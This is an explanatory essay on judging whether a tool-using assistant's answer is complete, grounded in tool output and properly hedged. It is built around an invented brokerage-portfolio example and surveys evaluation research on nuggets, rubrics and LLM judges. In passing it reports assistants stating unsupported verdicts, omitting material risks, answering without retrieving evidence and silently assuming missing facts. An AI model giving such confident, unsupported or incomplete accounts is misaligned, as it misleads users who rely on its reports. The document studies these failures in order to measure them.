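# Judging whether an assistant's answer to one question is complete and properly hedged when it relies on tools

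## The question, the tool record and the answer

A tool-augmented assistant is a language model that can call outside programs, such as a search engine or an account database, before it answers. It might look up the weather or a customer's bank balance. Judging one of its answers means deciding whether the answer contains what the question required, whether its statements follow from the data the tools returned, and whether it expresses more certainty than the data support.

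Personal finance is one field where such answers already reach the public. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting US subscribers to its Pro plan connect their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT, and MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026) lists "What's the biggest risk in my portfolio?" among the company's sample questions. The connection runs through Plaid, a firm that links apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT will offer personalized financial advice (if you connect your bank account)*, ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but it can't see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. In November, Cohen (2026), in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*, described ChatGPT, Claude and Muse as all pushing into personal finance.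 Reid's objection is to sharing the data, which is a separate issue from whether the answers are sound.

### From question to reply

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. An application sends the model the user's question and a list of tools it can use. The model responds with a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. The application runs the tool. It then sends the model the output, together with the original question and the call. The model either writes its final reply or makes further calls. In the guide's example, the user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls get_weather with Paris as the location, the tool returns a temperature of 25 and the unit C, and the model writes that the weather in Paris today is 25C.

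The model does not run the tool itself. It receives only what the application passes back, which may be structured figures, plain text or an error code. By default, the model determines how many calls to make, and it may make none. An answer can therefore describe the weather in Paris confidently even though no tool reported any weather. An answer's tool record consists of the calls behind it, with their arguments, the data returned and any errors.

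Take an invented case. A user has linked a brokerage account to an assistant and asks, "How risky is my portfolio?" The assistant makes two calls:

| Tool call | Arguments | Data returned | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get holdings | All linked accounts | One account worth $100,000 at yesterday's close: $40,000 in a short-term bond fund, $25,000 in a cash fund, $35,000 in one company's shares | None |
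| Get volatility | That account, past year | 7% | None |

Volatility measures how widely an investment's returns swing around their average, usually as a percentage per year. Here the tool calculated it from past prices. The assistant replies: "Your portfolio is low-risk. Its volatility over the past year was 7%, and most of it is in bonds and cash."

Both figures are right. The tool returned 7%, and the bond and cash funds hold most of the money, $65,000 of the $100,000. The problem is in the first sentence, where the assistant gives a verdict on risk. Neither tool returned a risk rating, so the verdict is the assistant's own, and it may not follow from the figures. The assistant also doesn't mention that more than a third of the money is in one company's shares. If those shares lost half their value, the account would lose $17,500. "Your portfolio" is also slightly too broad, since the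 tools read one linked account and the user may well have others.

### What the user sees and what an evaluator may see

The user sees a two-sentence reply. OpenAI's real product also has a dashboard that shows portfolio performance, so a careful user of a similar product might notice the shares there, but nothing in the reply would prompt her to look. An evaluator may see only what the user sees, or may also have the tool record and sometimes the notes the model wrote to itself between calls.

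The tool record makes a big difference when judging an answer. *Toucan* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) published 1.5 million tool-using conversations as training data. In one of them, a user asks about ENS, a service that gives readable names to addresses on the Ethereum blockchain, and about the name blockscout.eth in particular. The assistant makes one call with a long output and then looks up the name. The lookup returns a single address and some empty fields. The assistant gives that address correctly and adds that organisations use ENS names for branding and that the names prevent costly mistakes. Neither claim came from the lookup. They may have come from the other tool output or from the model's training, and a reader who has only the reply can't tell which.

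Two runs can end in identical replies. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) describe an assistant that answers questions about computer code. In one run it searches the files, opens one and finds the evidence; in the other it gives the same answer without retrieving anything. An evaluator who compares only the final answers has to give both runs the same mark. Elkoussy and Perez instead check the record for whether a search came before the answer, whether the assistant opened a file, and whether everything the answer names appears in some tool's output. The first run passes all three checks and the second fails all three. If the assistant answers from memory and its memory disagrees with the files, the answer will be wrong with no outward sign. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) starts from the same observation and scores the steps leading to an answer for inefficiency and hallucination,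 among other things.

The portfolio reply's two sentences would also look the same if the volatility tool had never run and the assistant had made up the 7%. An evaluator without the tool record can judge whether the reply is coherent and addresses the question, but can't tell whether it came from the user's account.

### Three questions about one answer

An evaluator who has the question, the tool record and the answer can check whether anything required is missing, whether each claim follows from the data, and whether the data support the answer's level of certainty.

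A required item is one point that an answer must convey to be complete. Information-retrieval researchers call it a nugget. Coverage is the share of required items that the answer conveys, and an omission is a required item that it leaves out. A claim is one statement that an evaluator can check on its own. It has support when the tool record establishes it as stated; many researchers call this groundedness or faithfulness. A hedge is a word or clause that limits a claim's certainty or scope, like "probably" or "in the account you linked". An answer overclaims when it states something more strongly, more broadly or with more certainty than the evidence establishes.

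An answer can fail on any one of these questions and pass on the other two. Suppose a complete answer to the portfolio question has to include the 7%, the $35,000 in one company's shares, and the fact that the figures cover only the linked account. An assistant might reply, "In the account you linked, which is all I can see, volatility over the past year was 7%, and 65% of the money is in bonds and cash." This reply follows from the record and overstates nothing, but it leaves out the shares, which somebody asking about risk would probably want to hear about first.

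If that reply also included the shares and the sentence "The bond fund holds only government bonds," it would be complete. But the tool record lists the fund only as a short-term bond fund and doesn't show who issued its bonds. The added sentence would therefore be unsupported, even if it happened to be true.

If we take the government bonds out again and the reply ends with "so you can count on swings of the same size next year," the answer is still complete but fails on certainty. Last year's volatility gives some reason to expect similar swings, but no reason to count on them.

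Strictly speaking, the forecast also lacks support, because the record doesn't establish it as stated. I think the two faults still deserve separate names, since an editor would fix them differently. The forecast can be fixed with a hedge, such as "If next year resembles last year, expect swings of roughly this size." A hedge wouldn't fix the sentence about government bonds, so the assistant would have to fetch more data or drop that sentence.

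An answer can also express too little certainty. "Volatility may have been somewhere around 7%, though it is hard to be sure" casts doubt on a number that the tool returned without qualification, so the user learns less than the assistant could have told them. Ideally, the certainty of the wording matches the evidence. Researchers use "calibration" for a related property, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Measuring that takes many answers, so an evaluator who has only one can only compare its wording with the evidence.

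The original reply fails on the first question because it omits the shares and doesn't mention that the tools covered only one account. How to judge "low-risk" is less clear. The fault is overconfidence if the evidence supports "fairly low-risk, judging by the past year", but if it supports no softened version, the verdict doesn't follow.

### Letting a model do the grading

People are still the most accurate evaluators of how an assistant reached its answer, according to *Beyond the Final Answer*. But answers have become so long and complex that researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer. The researcher writes a prompt containing instructions, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria), the material to grade, and the form the judge's verdict should take.

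*From Text to Voice* (2026) uses a very simple prompt that checks only tool choice. The judge receives a conversation, a list of available tools and the assistant's response, and returns 1 if the assistant picked the right tool, or correctly recognized that no tool was relevant, and 0 otherwise. An assistant that called the right account tool would score 1 even if its answer didn't mention risk.

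Other prompts require more of the judge. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the judge receives the assistant's replies and intermediate steps and decides whether the assistant achieved one subgoal. If the subgoal needs a tool and that tool is absent, the judge must mark the subgoal incomplete, even if the replies are correct. It must also do so if the assistant falsely implies that it called a tool. Elkoussy and Perez give their judge the question, the full record and the answer, and ask it whether the record supports every factual claim. They run the judge five times on each record and average the verdicts because a language model can give different verdicts on the same input.

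An LLM judge introduces errors of its own. *UniDoc-Bench* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) relies on an LLM judge for its main results and lists the judge's possible biases among its limitations.

### Two meanings of "complete"

A grader needs a definition of completeness, and the published ones differ in ways that change the verdict. Peng and colleagues built a test of 1,600 questions about 70,000 pages of PDF documents and had human annotators check the reference answers. They told the annotators to mark an answer complete only if it included every fact in the source that a full answer needed. In their worked example, the question is which businesses are located near a proposed development. The response names four but omits three others that the source lists, so the annotator marks it incomplete.

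To grade the systems under test, Peng and colleagues turn this into a count. An LLM judge extracts the necessary facts from the reference answer and checks whether each one appears in the system's response. It measures faithfulness separately, by checking facts against the source passages. An answer that names four of the seven businesses would score about 57%, whereas under the annotators' label it would count the same as an answer that names none. Even when Peng and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, exactly the passages, images and tables it needed, its average completeness was only 0.84.

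Xu and colleagues define completeness by what the user ends up with. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, receives the question, the intended tools and the whole conversation. It has to decide whether the assistant satisfied the user's goal from end to end, writing out its reasoning before it picks one of five ratings:

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| Very incomplete | Major requirements are missing and there is no usable outcome |
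| Incomplete | Some key requirements are missing and the user can't directly use the outcome |
| Partially complete | The assistant attempted the core steps, but the outcome takes effort from the user or lacks minor requirements |
| Mostly complete | The outcome meets most requirements, with small omissions or minor issues |
| Fully complete | The outcome is usable and meets every requirement |

In one of the published samples, a user asks the assistant to outline a policy document's structure, change the date throughout, and add some footnotes. The assistant used one of the three intended tools, and the judge scored its completeness at 2. It is hard to say how far to trust such scores, because Xu and colleagues report no comparison between LLM judges and human annotators for completeness. They did compare the two on 50 samples, but with the prompt that rates the quality of the questions.

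The two definitions can give different results for the portfolio. Under the UniDoc-Bench definition, the "low-risk" reply is incomplete, at least if a full answer needs the shares, because the data includes them. Under the TOUCAN definition, it might do rather well, because the user asked how risky her portfolio was and got a verdict with two reasons. A judge could notice the missing shares in the conversation, but the prompt doesn't require it to search the tool outputs for facts the reply omitted.

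Suppose a reply lists only the three holdings and the 7%. It passes the UniDoc-Bench test because it includes every relevant fact in the source. But the user still has to work out for herself how risky all this is, so the reply is partially complete at best on the TOUCAN scale. The definitions also differ when a tool fails. If the source comes back empty, a definition based on counting its facts can't be applied, while Xu and colleagues have their judge give credit for a working alternative.

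When an assistant answers a question from fetched data, the UniDoc-Bench definition seems to me the better starting point, because the evaluator must search the data for what the reply left out. The TOUCAN definition is also needed, to catch replies that recite facts without answering the question. Neither definition specifies which facts are necessary. Peng and colleagues get their list from a reference answer that people have checked, but nobody has written a reference answer for how risky this user's portfolio is.

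## Listing what one question requires

Without a reference answer, the evaluator has to write the list of required items herself. Some items come from the question's wording, some from the user's purpose in asking it, and some from facts in the tool record that could change what the user does next. It is best to write the list before studying the reply, because a fluent reply makes the facts it includes seem like the natural ones to include.

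### One true answer or all of them

Philosophers and linguists disagree about what counts as an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Questions* cites the logicians Belnap and Steel, for whom an answer is whatever "completely, but just completely, answers the question." In Groenendijk and Stokhof's 1984 theory, a question has exactly one true and exhaustive answer in any given situation. If only Paul and Nina are coming to dinner, the answer to "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" is that Paul and Nina are coming and nobody else is. "Paul is coming" is true but incomplete.

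The strict theory is hard to apply to "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" *Questions and Relevance* uses this question and "Who has got a light?" to show that some questions have several true and appropriate answers. A tourist needs one kiosk, and a list of every kiosk in the city would slow him down. Linguists say that the dinner question has a mention-all reading and the newspaper question a mention-some reading.

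The wording alone doesn't settle which reading is right. A distributor checking where his papers are on sale could ask the newspaper question in the same words and want a list of every kiosk. In *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, van Rooy argues that people ask questions because the answers help them make a decision, and that the decision they face determines how much they need to hear.

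"How risky is my portfolio?" falls somewhere between the two readings. "Its volatility was 7%" is true and relevant, but it probably doesn't settle anything for the user. But she also doesn't need every true statement about risk, such as how the bond fund would respond to each possible change in interest rates.

The philosopher Paul Grice covered both faults with his maxim of quantity, which is that speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. A true answer can mislead a listener who assumes the speaker is following this maxim, because she will draw conclusions from what is left out. If the host says "Paul is coming," the guest concludes that Nina isn't. *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (2022) calls this an exhaustive reading, in which the listener assumes that the stronger statements the speaker could have made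 are false. Someone who reads that most of her portfolio is in bonds and cash may likewise conclude that the rest is nothing to worry about. The same paper shows that a standard probabilistic model of conversation can also predict the opposite, that the listener assumes the unmentioned alternative is true. But an assistant shouldn't rely on the user to guess that a third of her money is in one company.

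### Which facts are material

A fact is material if learning it could change what the user does. Decision theory makes this precise. Let *a₀* be the action she would take without knowing a fact *F*, and let *EU(a | F)* be the expected value to her of action *a* once *F* is known. Then the fact is worth

*V(F) = maxₐ EU(a | F) − EU(a₀ | F)*

to her, which is the gain from being able to choose again. If she would do the same thing anyway, the gain is zero.

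Suppose the user plans to buy a house in March with the money in the account. If she doesn't know about the shares, she will leave everything where it is. Say there is a 10% chance that the shares halve before March, which would cost her $20,000, including what she would lose on the failed purchase. Keeping the shares then has an expected cost of $2,000, while selling now would cost $1,000 in tax and forgone gains. Knowing about the shares is worth $1,000 to her because it would lead her to sell. Knowing whether the bond fund holds government or company bonds is worth nothing if she would keep the fund either way.

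An evaluator usually doesn't know what the user is deciding, let alone the probabilities involved. She can still ask which facts would change the decision for many of the people who might ask this question, and count those as vital items. A fact is a minor item if it helps the user interpret the answer but would change the decision only in unusual circumstances.

### The list for the portfolio

The list for "How risky is my portfolio?" has five vital items and two minor ones:

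| Item | What the reply must convey | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | A direct answer about how risky the portfolio is | Vital |
| B | Volatility of 7%, and that the figure covers the past year | Vital |
| C | 35% of the money is in one company's shares | Vital |
| D | The size of a plausible loss, such as $17,500 if those shares halve | Vital |
| E | How much the risk matters depends on when the user needs the money | Vital |
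| F | 65% of the money is in bond and cash funds | Minor |
| G | The figures cover only the linked account, at yesterday's closing prices | Minor |

Only A comes straight from the user's words. B and C come from the tool record, and B includes the period because last year may have been unusually calm. D takes some arithmetic. Few people can turn 7% volatility into a sum of money, and those who try may get about $7,000, which is much less than they would lose if the shares halved. The evaluator shouldn't insist on the halving example, because a reply that works out the loss from a one-third fall, about $11,700, conveys the same point. This makes D a mention-some question within the list.

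From F, the user learns what is happening with the rest of the money, which is reassuring but unlikely to change her mind once she knows about C. G is minor because she chose which account to link, and one day's price changes rarely matter much. G would become vital if she had most of her savings elsewhere or if the market had crashed this morning.

### Is the user's timing a fair requirement?

E is the item a reasonable evaluator might strike out. The user never said when she needs the money, and the date isn't in the tool record either. She asked about the portfolio, which holds the same funds and shares whether she plans to spend the money in March or in twenty years. Once an evaluator starts adding things the user didn't ask about, it is hard to know where to stop. Her age, debts and job security all affect how well she could bear a loss, and a reply that covered all of them would break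 the second half of Grice's maxim.

The case for E starts from what she is likely to do with the answer. If the shares halve and she needs the money in March, she may lose the house, whereas if she needs it in twenty years, she can make up much of the loss from later savings. Ross and Lo (2026) write in *One Size Fits None* that a suitable investment recommendation has to reflect the client's investment horizon and need for ready cash, along with her risk tolerance, age and income. The assistant didn't make a recommendation, but people who ask how risky their portfolio is are often wondering whether to change it.

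E should stay on the list, in a narrow form. "Risk depends on your time horizon" is true of every portfolio, so a reply shouldn't get credit for saying it. The reply has to connect the timing to this portfolio, which it can do in one sentence, for example by pointing out that a fall in the shares would do the most damage if she needs the money soon. The other personal facts can stay off the list, because the timing makes the clearest difference to how she should read C and D. Still, this is a judgment, and two careful evaluators are most likely to disagree about E.

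### How researchers write longer lists

Seven items are enough for a short question about one account. Researchers who test assistants on harder questions compile much longer lists and have tried several ways of writing them.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relied entirely on people to write and review the prompts and criteria in *ResearchRubrics*. The dataset has 101 prompts for "deep research" systems, which search the web at length and write reports, and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 per prompt. The work took more than 2,800 hours. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second commented until both were satisfied, and a third made a final independent review. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning people with a strong science or engineering background who are good at designing tasks. They worked only in domains they knew, but they weren't specialists in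 each prompt's subject.

Their criteria include explicit requirements, which the user stated, and implicit requirements, which a well-informed person would expect. If the user asks for an explanation of a medical treatment, a good answer also mentions side effects or costs. Item E is an implicit requirement. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and those weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory. Negative criteria describe mistakes, such as false statements or irrelevant tangents, which a list of required items leaves out. An evaluator could add a negative criterion to the portfolio list for claiming that bond funds can't lose money.

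Google's Gemini Deep Research, the best of the three commercial systems that Sharma and colleagues tested, met 67.7% of the weighted criteria when partly satisfied criteria earned half credit. Missed implicit requirements and poor synthesis of information together accounted for 45–50% of the failures. These were 2025 systems, and newer ones may well do better. The result is awkward for E in one respect, because the rubric writers had marked most of the missed implicit requirements optional. Their practice suggests that meeting an unstated requirement is more often a sign of an excellent answer than a condition of an adequate one.

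Sharma and colleagues also tested how the wording of criteria affects grading. Adding a short example to each criterion slightly increased an LLM judge's agreement with human graders. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria made agreement much worse. For the reports by Gemini Deep Research, it fell from 0.76 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. So "states a plausible loss (e.g., $17,500 if the shares halve)" is probably a better criterion than a paragraph about the many ways to convey downside risk.

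*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of flat lists of requirements. Suppose a user asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, and there are seven good examples. If each dish is a separate requirement, an answer with two excellent examples looks mostly incomplete. The paper's benchmark, GAMUT, gives each item a type. A strict list, such as the core ingredients of a dish, requires every member. A flexible list requires enough members but no particular one. These two types are close to the mention-all and mention-some readings, applied to one part of an answer at a time. Other types cover single facts, ordered steps and relationships between things.

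Fixed rules then turn this structure into yes-or-no checks, because LLM judges grade simple checks more consistently. The seven dishes become one check of the highest importance, "mention at least 2 of the following," and seven less important checks, one for each dish. Naming two of the dishes meets the requirement, and naming more earns extra credit. Naming a dish outside the seven doesn't affect the grade.

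In the portfolio list, C would be a single fact. D would be a flexible list of possible losses, and the reply would need to include one of them. E would be a relationship, so under the rules it would have separate checks. A reply would pass one by mentioning when the user needs the money, and another by explaining that needing it soon makes a fall in the shares more serious. "It depends on your time horizon" would pass only the first.

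GAMUT has 1,813 questions about things people photographed, mostly with smart glasses. A wearer looking at a flaky pastry might ask what technique produces the layers. A language model proposed the questions and the reference facts, and human annotators checked and revised them. Of the 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%. The score gives important checks more weight and penalizes contradictions, so it isn't simply the share of facts included. Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped write the questions and rubrics, which may have raised its score despite the human review.

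Both benchmarks need a lot of human work. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the list and then look for what it left out. The model drafts five rubrics for a task. Rubricon keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's replies from a weak model's, then adds criteria in four steps. First, it borrows useful criteria from the rejected drafts. Second, it breaks the prompt into separate requirements and looks for any that the rubric doesn't cover. Third, it generates deliberately bad replies that the rubric might wrongly accept, and has another model identify their flaws. Fourth, it generates a reply meant to satisfy every criterion, and a reviewer shown only the task and the reply points out what is still missing. Rubricon then removes criteria that weak models pass noticeably more often than strong ones, and criteria that an evasive reply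 could satisfy.

To test the result, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' replies with the generated rubric and again with one written by experts. They measured agreement between the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. These are the averages over four benchmarks after each step of the first round:

| Step | Criteria per rubric | Agreement with expert rubrics |
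|---|---|---|
| Best of five drafts | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Borrow from rejected drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Compare with the prompt | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Find flaws in bad replies | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Find omissions in good replies | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Prune | 26.7 | 0.408 |

Looking at replies and removing bad criteria both improved average agreement, but rereading the prompt for missed requirements did not. Since the steps build on one another, a different order might have divided the gains differently. A second round brought agreement to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method. That is still far from 1, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review the generated rubrics.

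An evaluator with a single question can do the last two steps by hand. She writes a reply that covers A to D, F and G but leaves out E, then asks someone who hasn't seen the list what is missing. If that person asks when the user needs the money, E belongs on the list. She can then check each item to see whether an evasive reply could satisfy it. Such a reply could satisfy a loosely worded E, which is another reason to require the connection to this portfolio.

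### What an expert notices is missing

An evaluator who doesn't know the subject may not realize that a fact is missing. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists evaluate a system's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. The researchers identified 20 kinds of error in seven categories from 68 question-answer pairs, then tried the scheme with ten more scientists.

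In one case, someone asked how engineers had carried out "shake-down" testing of a microphone array, meaning the trial runs before regular use. The system gave a place and a year and reported that only 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. The expert called this "accurate but incomplete." The answer left out the main shakedown test, which had produced most of the lessons that improved the array. The expert also noticed that the answer had the sequence of tests wrong. A model developer who reviewed the same answer said it lacked detail and crucial information, but didn't notice the error in the sequence.

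The expert was judging which omission was material. The answer surely left out many true details about the testing, and the expert picked the one that explained what the engineers had learned. The experts in the study spotted errors of correctness and completeness without help. The written scheme seemed to help them with other problems, particularly subtle fabrications and bad citations. This suggests that someone who knows about investing should write or check the portfolio list, and that a general template for complete answers would be a poor substitute.

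### When the user leaves out a fact

Users don't always know which facts matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) describes a survey in which US federal judges and court clerks reported that people without lawyers often leave material information out of their filings. Someone who doesn't know the law can't easily tell which facts are material. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which language models given incomplete prompts silently assumed the missing facts and answered 41.1% of the time.

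Even when the user supplies everything, the assistant may use only part of it. Ross and Lo invented 1,000 client profiles and asked four OpenAI models to build a portfolio for each from the same 20 products. They varied characteristics such as age, income and savings almost independently across the profiles so that they could estimate the influence of each one. Then they fitted simple statistical models that predict the advice from the profile.

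In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight. Age and investment horizon accounted for much less, and income for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly. Ross and Lo measured this concentration by squaring each characteristic's share of the weight and adding the squares. The result is 1 if one characteristic has all the weight and approaches zero if many share it equally. For GPT-4o's advice on stocks, it was 0.78. Giving GPT-4o web search reduced the figure for its advice on cash and savings by 65% but raised it for stocks by 16%.

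Ross and Lo argue that the right portfolio for a client shouldn't depend almost entirely on a single answer, though they don't claim to know what that portfolio is. This means that a reply can repeat the user's horizon without having used it, so Item E should require the reply to explain what difference the timing makes.

Stated risk tolerance is also an unreliable basis for advice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. Of the four possible answers, 41% of people chose a different one the second time. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven language models the profiles of 800 of these households, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, with everything else unchanged. The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average,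 depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Asking a model the same thing twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

Some people really had changed their minds, especially since a financial crisis came between the two surveys. The assistant can't tell them apart from people who simply ticked a different box that day. Bakshi and colleagues tested whether asking the client would help, using 200 of the households and scripted replies. In each case the model saw the client's earlier answer and a new one. Some clients gave the same answer again. For others the new answer was one level away, and when the adviser asked about it, the client said either that it was a mistake or that it was deliberate.

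When the models advised immediately, a mistaken answer moved the recommended share of stocks by 33.5 points on average. A warning in the prompt that such answers are unreliable cut this shift to 17.8 points, but it also halved the models' response to deliberate changes. Asking a clarifying question cut the shift from mistaken answers to 1.9 points, and the models still responded fully when the client confirmed the change. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is a best case, because the scripted clients answered clearly and the models didn't have to work out what to ask. Real users might answer vaguely or not know the answer.

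The warning also raised the advised stock holding from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk. Bakshi and colleagues distinguish a client's willingness to take risk, which is hers to state, from her capacity to bear it, which depends on factors such as age, income and wealth. An assistant that guesses at her willingness from her other circumstances may correct a careless answer or override a considered one. The same goes for E. An assistant shouldn't assume that a 30-year-old has decades to wait, because she may be about to buy a house.

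### When a question or a conditional answer is complete

If the assistant doesn't know when the user needs the money, it can ask her, or it can give one answer in case she needs it soon and another in case she doesn't. An evaluator has to decide whether either reply is complete.

A reply that only asks a clarifying question is complete for that turn only if the assistant could say nothing useful without the user's answer. "How much of my savings should be in stocks?" comes close. Any single percentage would be a guess without knowing the user's timing and willingness to take risk, so asking seems worth the delay under the clarification test. For "How risky is my portfolio?", however, the assistant already has what it needs for A to D and both minor items, so replying only "When do you need the money?" would hold back nearly everything she asked for. A clarifying question is also a poor excuse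 for an incomplete answer if a tool could have fetched the missing fact.

A conditional answer can be complete even if the assistant never finds out which condition holds. The user usually knows when she needs her money, so she can pick the branch that applies to her. The branches have to cover the likely cases and give different answers. If she doesn't know the missing fact either, a conditional answer helps her less, though it may show her what to find out. It also becomes impractical when too many facts are missing. Four facts with two possible values each give 16 combinations, which are too many for a useful answer. The assistant should then ask about the fact that matters most.

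The best reply about the portfolio does both. It could read: "Your portfolio has been steady, but it has one large risk. In the account you linked, at yesterday's prices, 65% of the money is in bonds and cash, and volatility over the past year was 7%. But 35% is in one company's shares, and if they halved you would lose $17,500. That could be a serious loss if you need the money within a couple of years, but you would have time to make it up if you won't need it for twenty. When do you expect to need it?" This reply covers all seven items in about 90 words. The user can act on it without replying, and if she does reply, the assistant can be more specific.

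## Scoring coverage and finding omissions

The assistant's original reply was: "Your portfolio is low-risk. Its volatility over the past year was 7%, and most of it is in bonds and cash." This covers items A, B and F on the seven-item list, but not C, D, E or G. The evaluator then has to turn these results into a score. Assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began scoring answers by counting nuggets in 2003, and a language model can now do most of the counting.

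### How AutoNuggetizer scores an answer

In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) describe AutoNuggetizer, a program that writes a list of items and marks answers against it. They used it in a 2024 NIST evaluation of systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. The evaluation had 301 questions from Bing's search logs and allowed answers of up to 400 words.

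The program starts with documents that another model-based tool has rated as at least related to the question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, goes through these documents, updating a list of items as it reads. The prompt specifies at most 30 items of 1 to 12 words each, without repetition and in order of importance. GPT-4o then labels each item "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" ("minor" in the portfolio list) if it is worth including but not essential. The program keeps the 20 most important items.

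To mark an answer, GPT-4o receives the question, the answer and up to ten items at a time. It labels each item "support" if the answer captures it fully, "partial support" if the answer captures part of it, and "not support" if the answer captures none of it. The answer can use different words from the item. The labels are a little confusing because "support" here means only that the answer contains the item, whether or not any source backs it up.

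One of the questions was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, in which European traders shipped enslaved Africans to the Americas. GPT-4o's labels for one answer included these:

| Item | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Fully |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly |
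| Rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Fully |
| Rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | Minor | Partly |

AutoNuggetizer then calculates two scores:

*Vital coverage = vital items fully conveyed ÷ all vital items*

*Coverage of all items = items fully conveyed ÷ all items*

A partly conveyed item counts as zero. On these five items alone, vital coverage is 2/4, or 0.50, and coverage of all items is 2/5, or 0.40. Giving partly conveyed items half credit would raise the scores substantially, to 0.63 and 0.60.

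The label for firearms looks too harsh. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) prints the whole answer, which lists "gold, guns, and other goods from Europe" among the benefits the rulers received. The answer also says the rulers exchanged captives for European goods, often luxury items or weapons. Most readers would probably say the answer conveys the firearms item. Marking it as fully conveyed would raise vital coverage from 0.50 to 0.75.

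### The portfolio reply's score

The portfolio list has five vital items, A to E, and the reply conveys A and B. Its vital coverage is therefore 2/5, or 0.40. It also conveys F, one of the two minor items, so its coverage of all items is 3/7, or 0.43. E was the item on which careful evaluators were most likely to disagree, and the scores depend on what happens to it:

| Treatment of E (when the user needs the money) | Vital coverage | Coverage of all items |
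|---|---|---|
| Vital | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Minor | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Not on the list | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

With so few items, changing one mark can change a score a lot. If an evaluator decided that "past year" was too vague for B, vital coverage would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. Marking F as only partly conveyed, because the reply has "most of it" instead of 65%, would cut coverage of all items to 2/7, or 0.29, without affecting vital coverage. Reporting either score to two decimal places makes it look more precise than it is.

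Replies with equal scores can also differ greatly. Suppose the assistant had replied, "35% of your money is in one company's shares, and if they halved you would lose $17,500." That reply conveys C and D but nothing else on the list. Its vital coverage is also 0.40, and its coverage of all items is only 0.29. But someone worried about risk would surely learn more from it than from the original reply. An evaluator should therefore report the missing items along with the score, as in "0.40, missing C, D and E", so that whoever has to fix the reply knows what to add.

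The original reply also gets full coverage credit for A because "low-risk" directly answers the question, and it would get the same credit if the verdict were false. Pradeep and colleagues deliberately leave hallucinations and citations out of their scores, so an evaluator has to check those separately.

### Agreement with human assessors

To test AutoNuggetizer, Pradeep and colleagues compared its rankings of systems with rankings based on human marking. NIST assessors had marked the answers that 45 entries in the evaluation gave to 56 questions. For 36 of the questions, they edited a list of items drafted by GPT-4o, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20, they wrote the list themselves, which took about two and a half hours each.

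Pradeep and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. It takes every pair of systems and subtracts the share that the two rankings order differently from the share that they order the same way. If there are no ties, the two rankings agree on (1 + tau)/2 of the pairs. These are the results for vital coverage on the 36 questions with edited lists:

| What the rankings compare | Kendall's tau | Pairs ordered the same way, ignoring ties |
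|---|---|---|
| Whole systems, scored over all the questions | 0.887 | About 94% |
| Answers to one question, averaged over the questions | 0.490 | About 75% |
| All answers to all questions | 0.328 | About 66% |

Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. The program is therefore good at ranking whole systems but much worse at picking the better of two answers. Agreement on whole systems was lower, at 0.727, for the 20 questions whose lists people wrote from scratch. Part of that drop comes from having fewer questions, since a 20-question subset of the edited lists gave 0.826.

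Averaging explains much of why GPT-4o scores systems more reliably than single answers. If it marks one answer too harshly and the next too generously, the errors partly cancel in the system's average. When the errors are independent and have a typical size of *s*, the error in an average over *n* questions is about *s*/√*n*, so over 36 questions it is about a sixth of the error on a single question. But someone checking whether one reply about one portfolio is complete has no other scores to average. Pradeep and colleagues call their framework "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers."

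Agreement on single questions improved when people wrote or edited the items and GPT-4o only marked the answers. With the edited lists, tau for answers to the same question rose from 0.490 to 0.662, which means about 83% of pairs were ranked in the same order. If a person has time only to write the list or to mark the answers, writing the list looks more useful.

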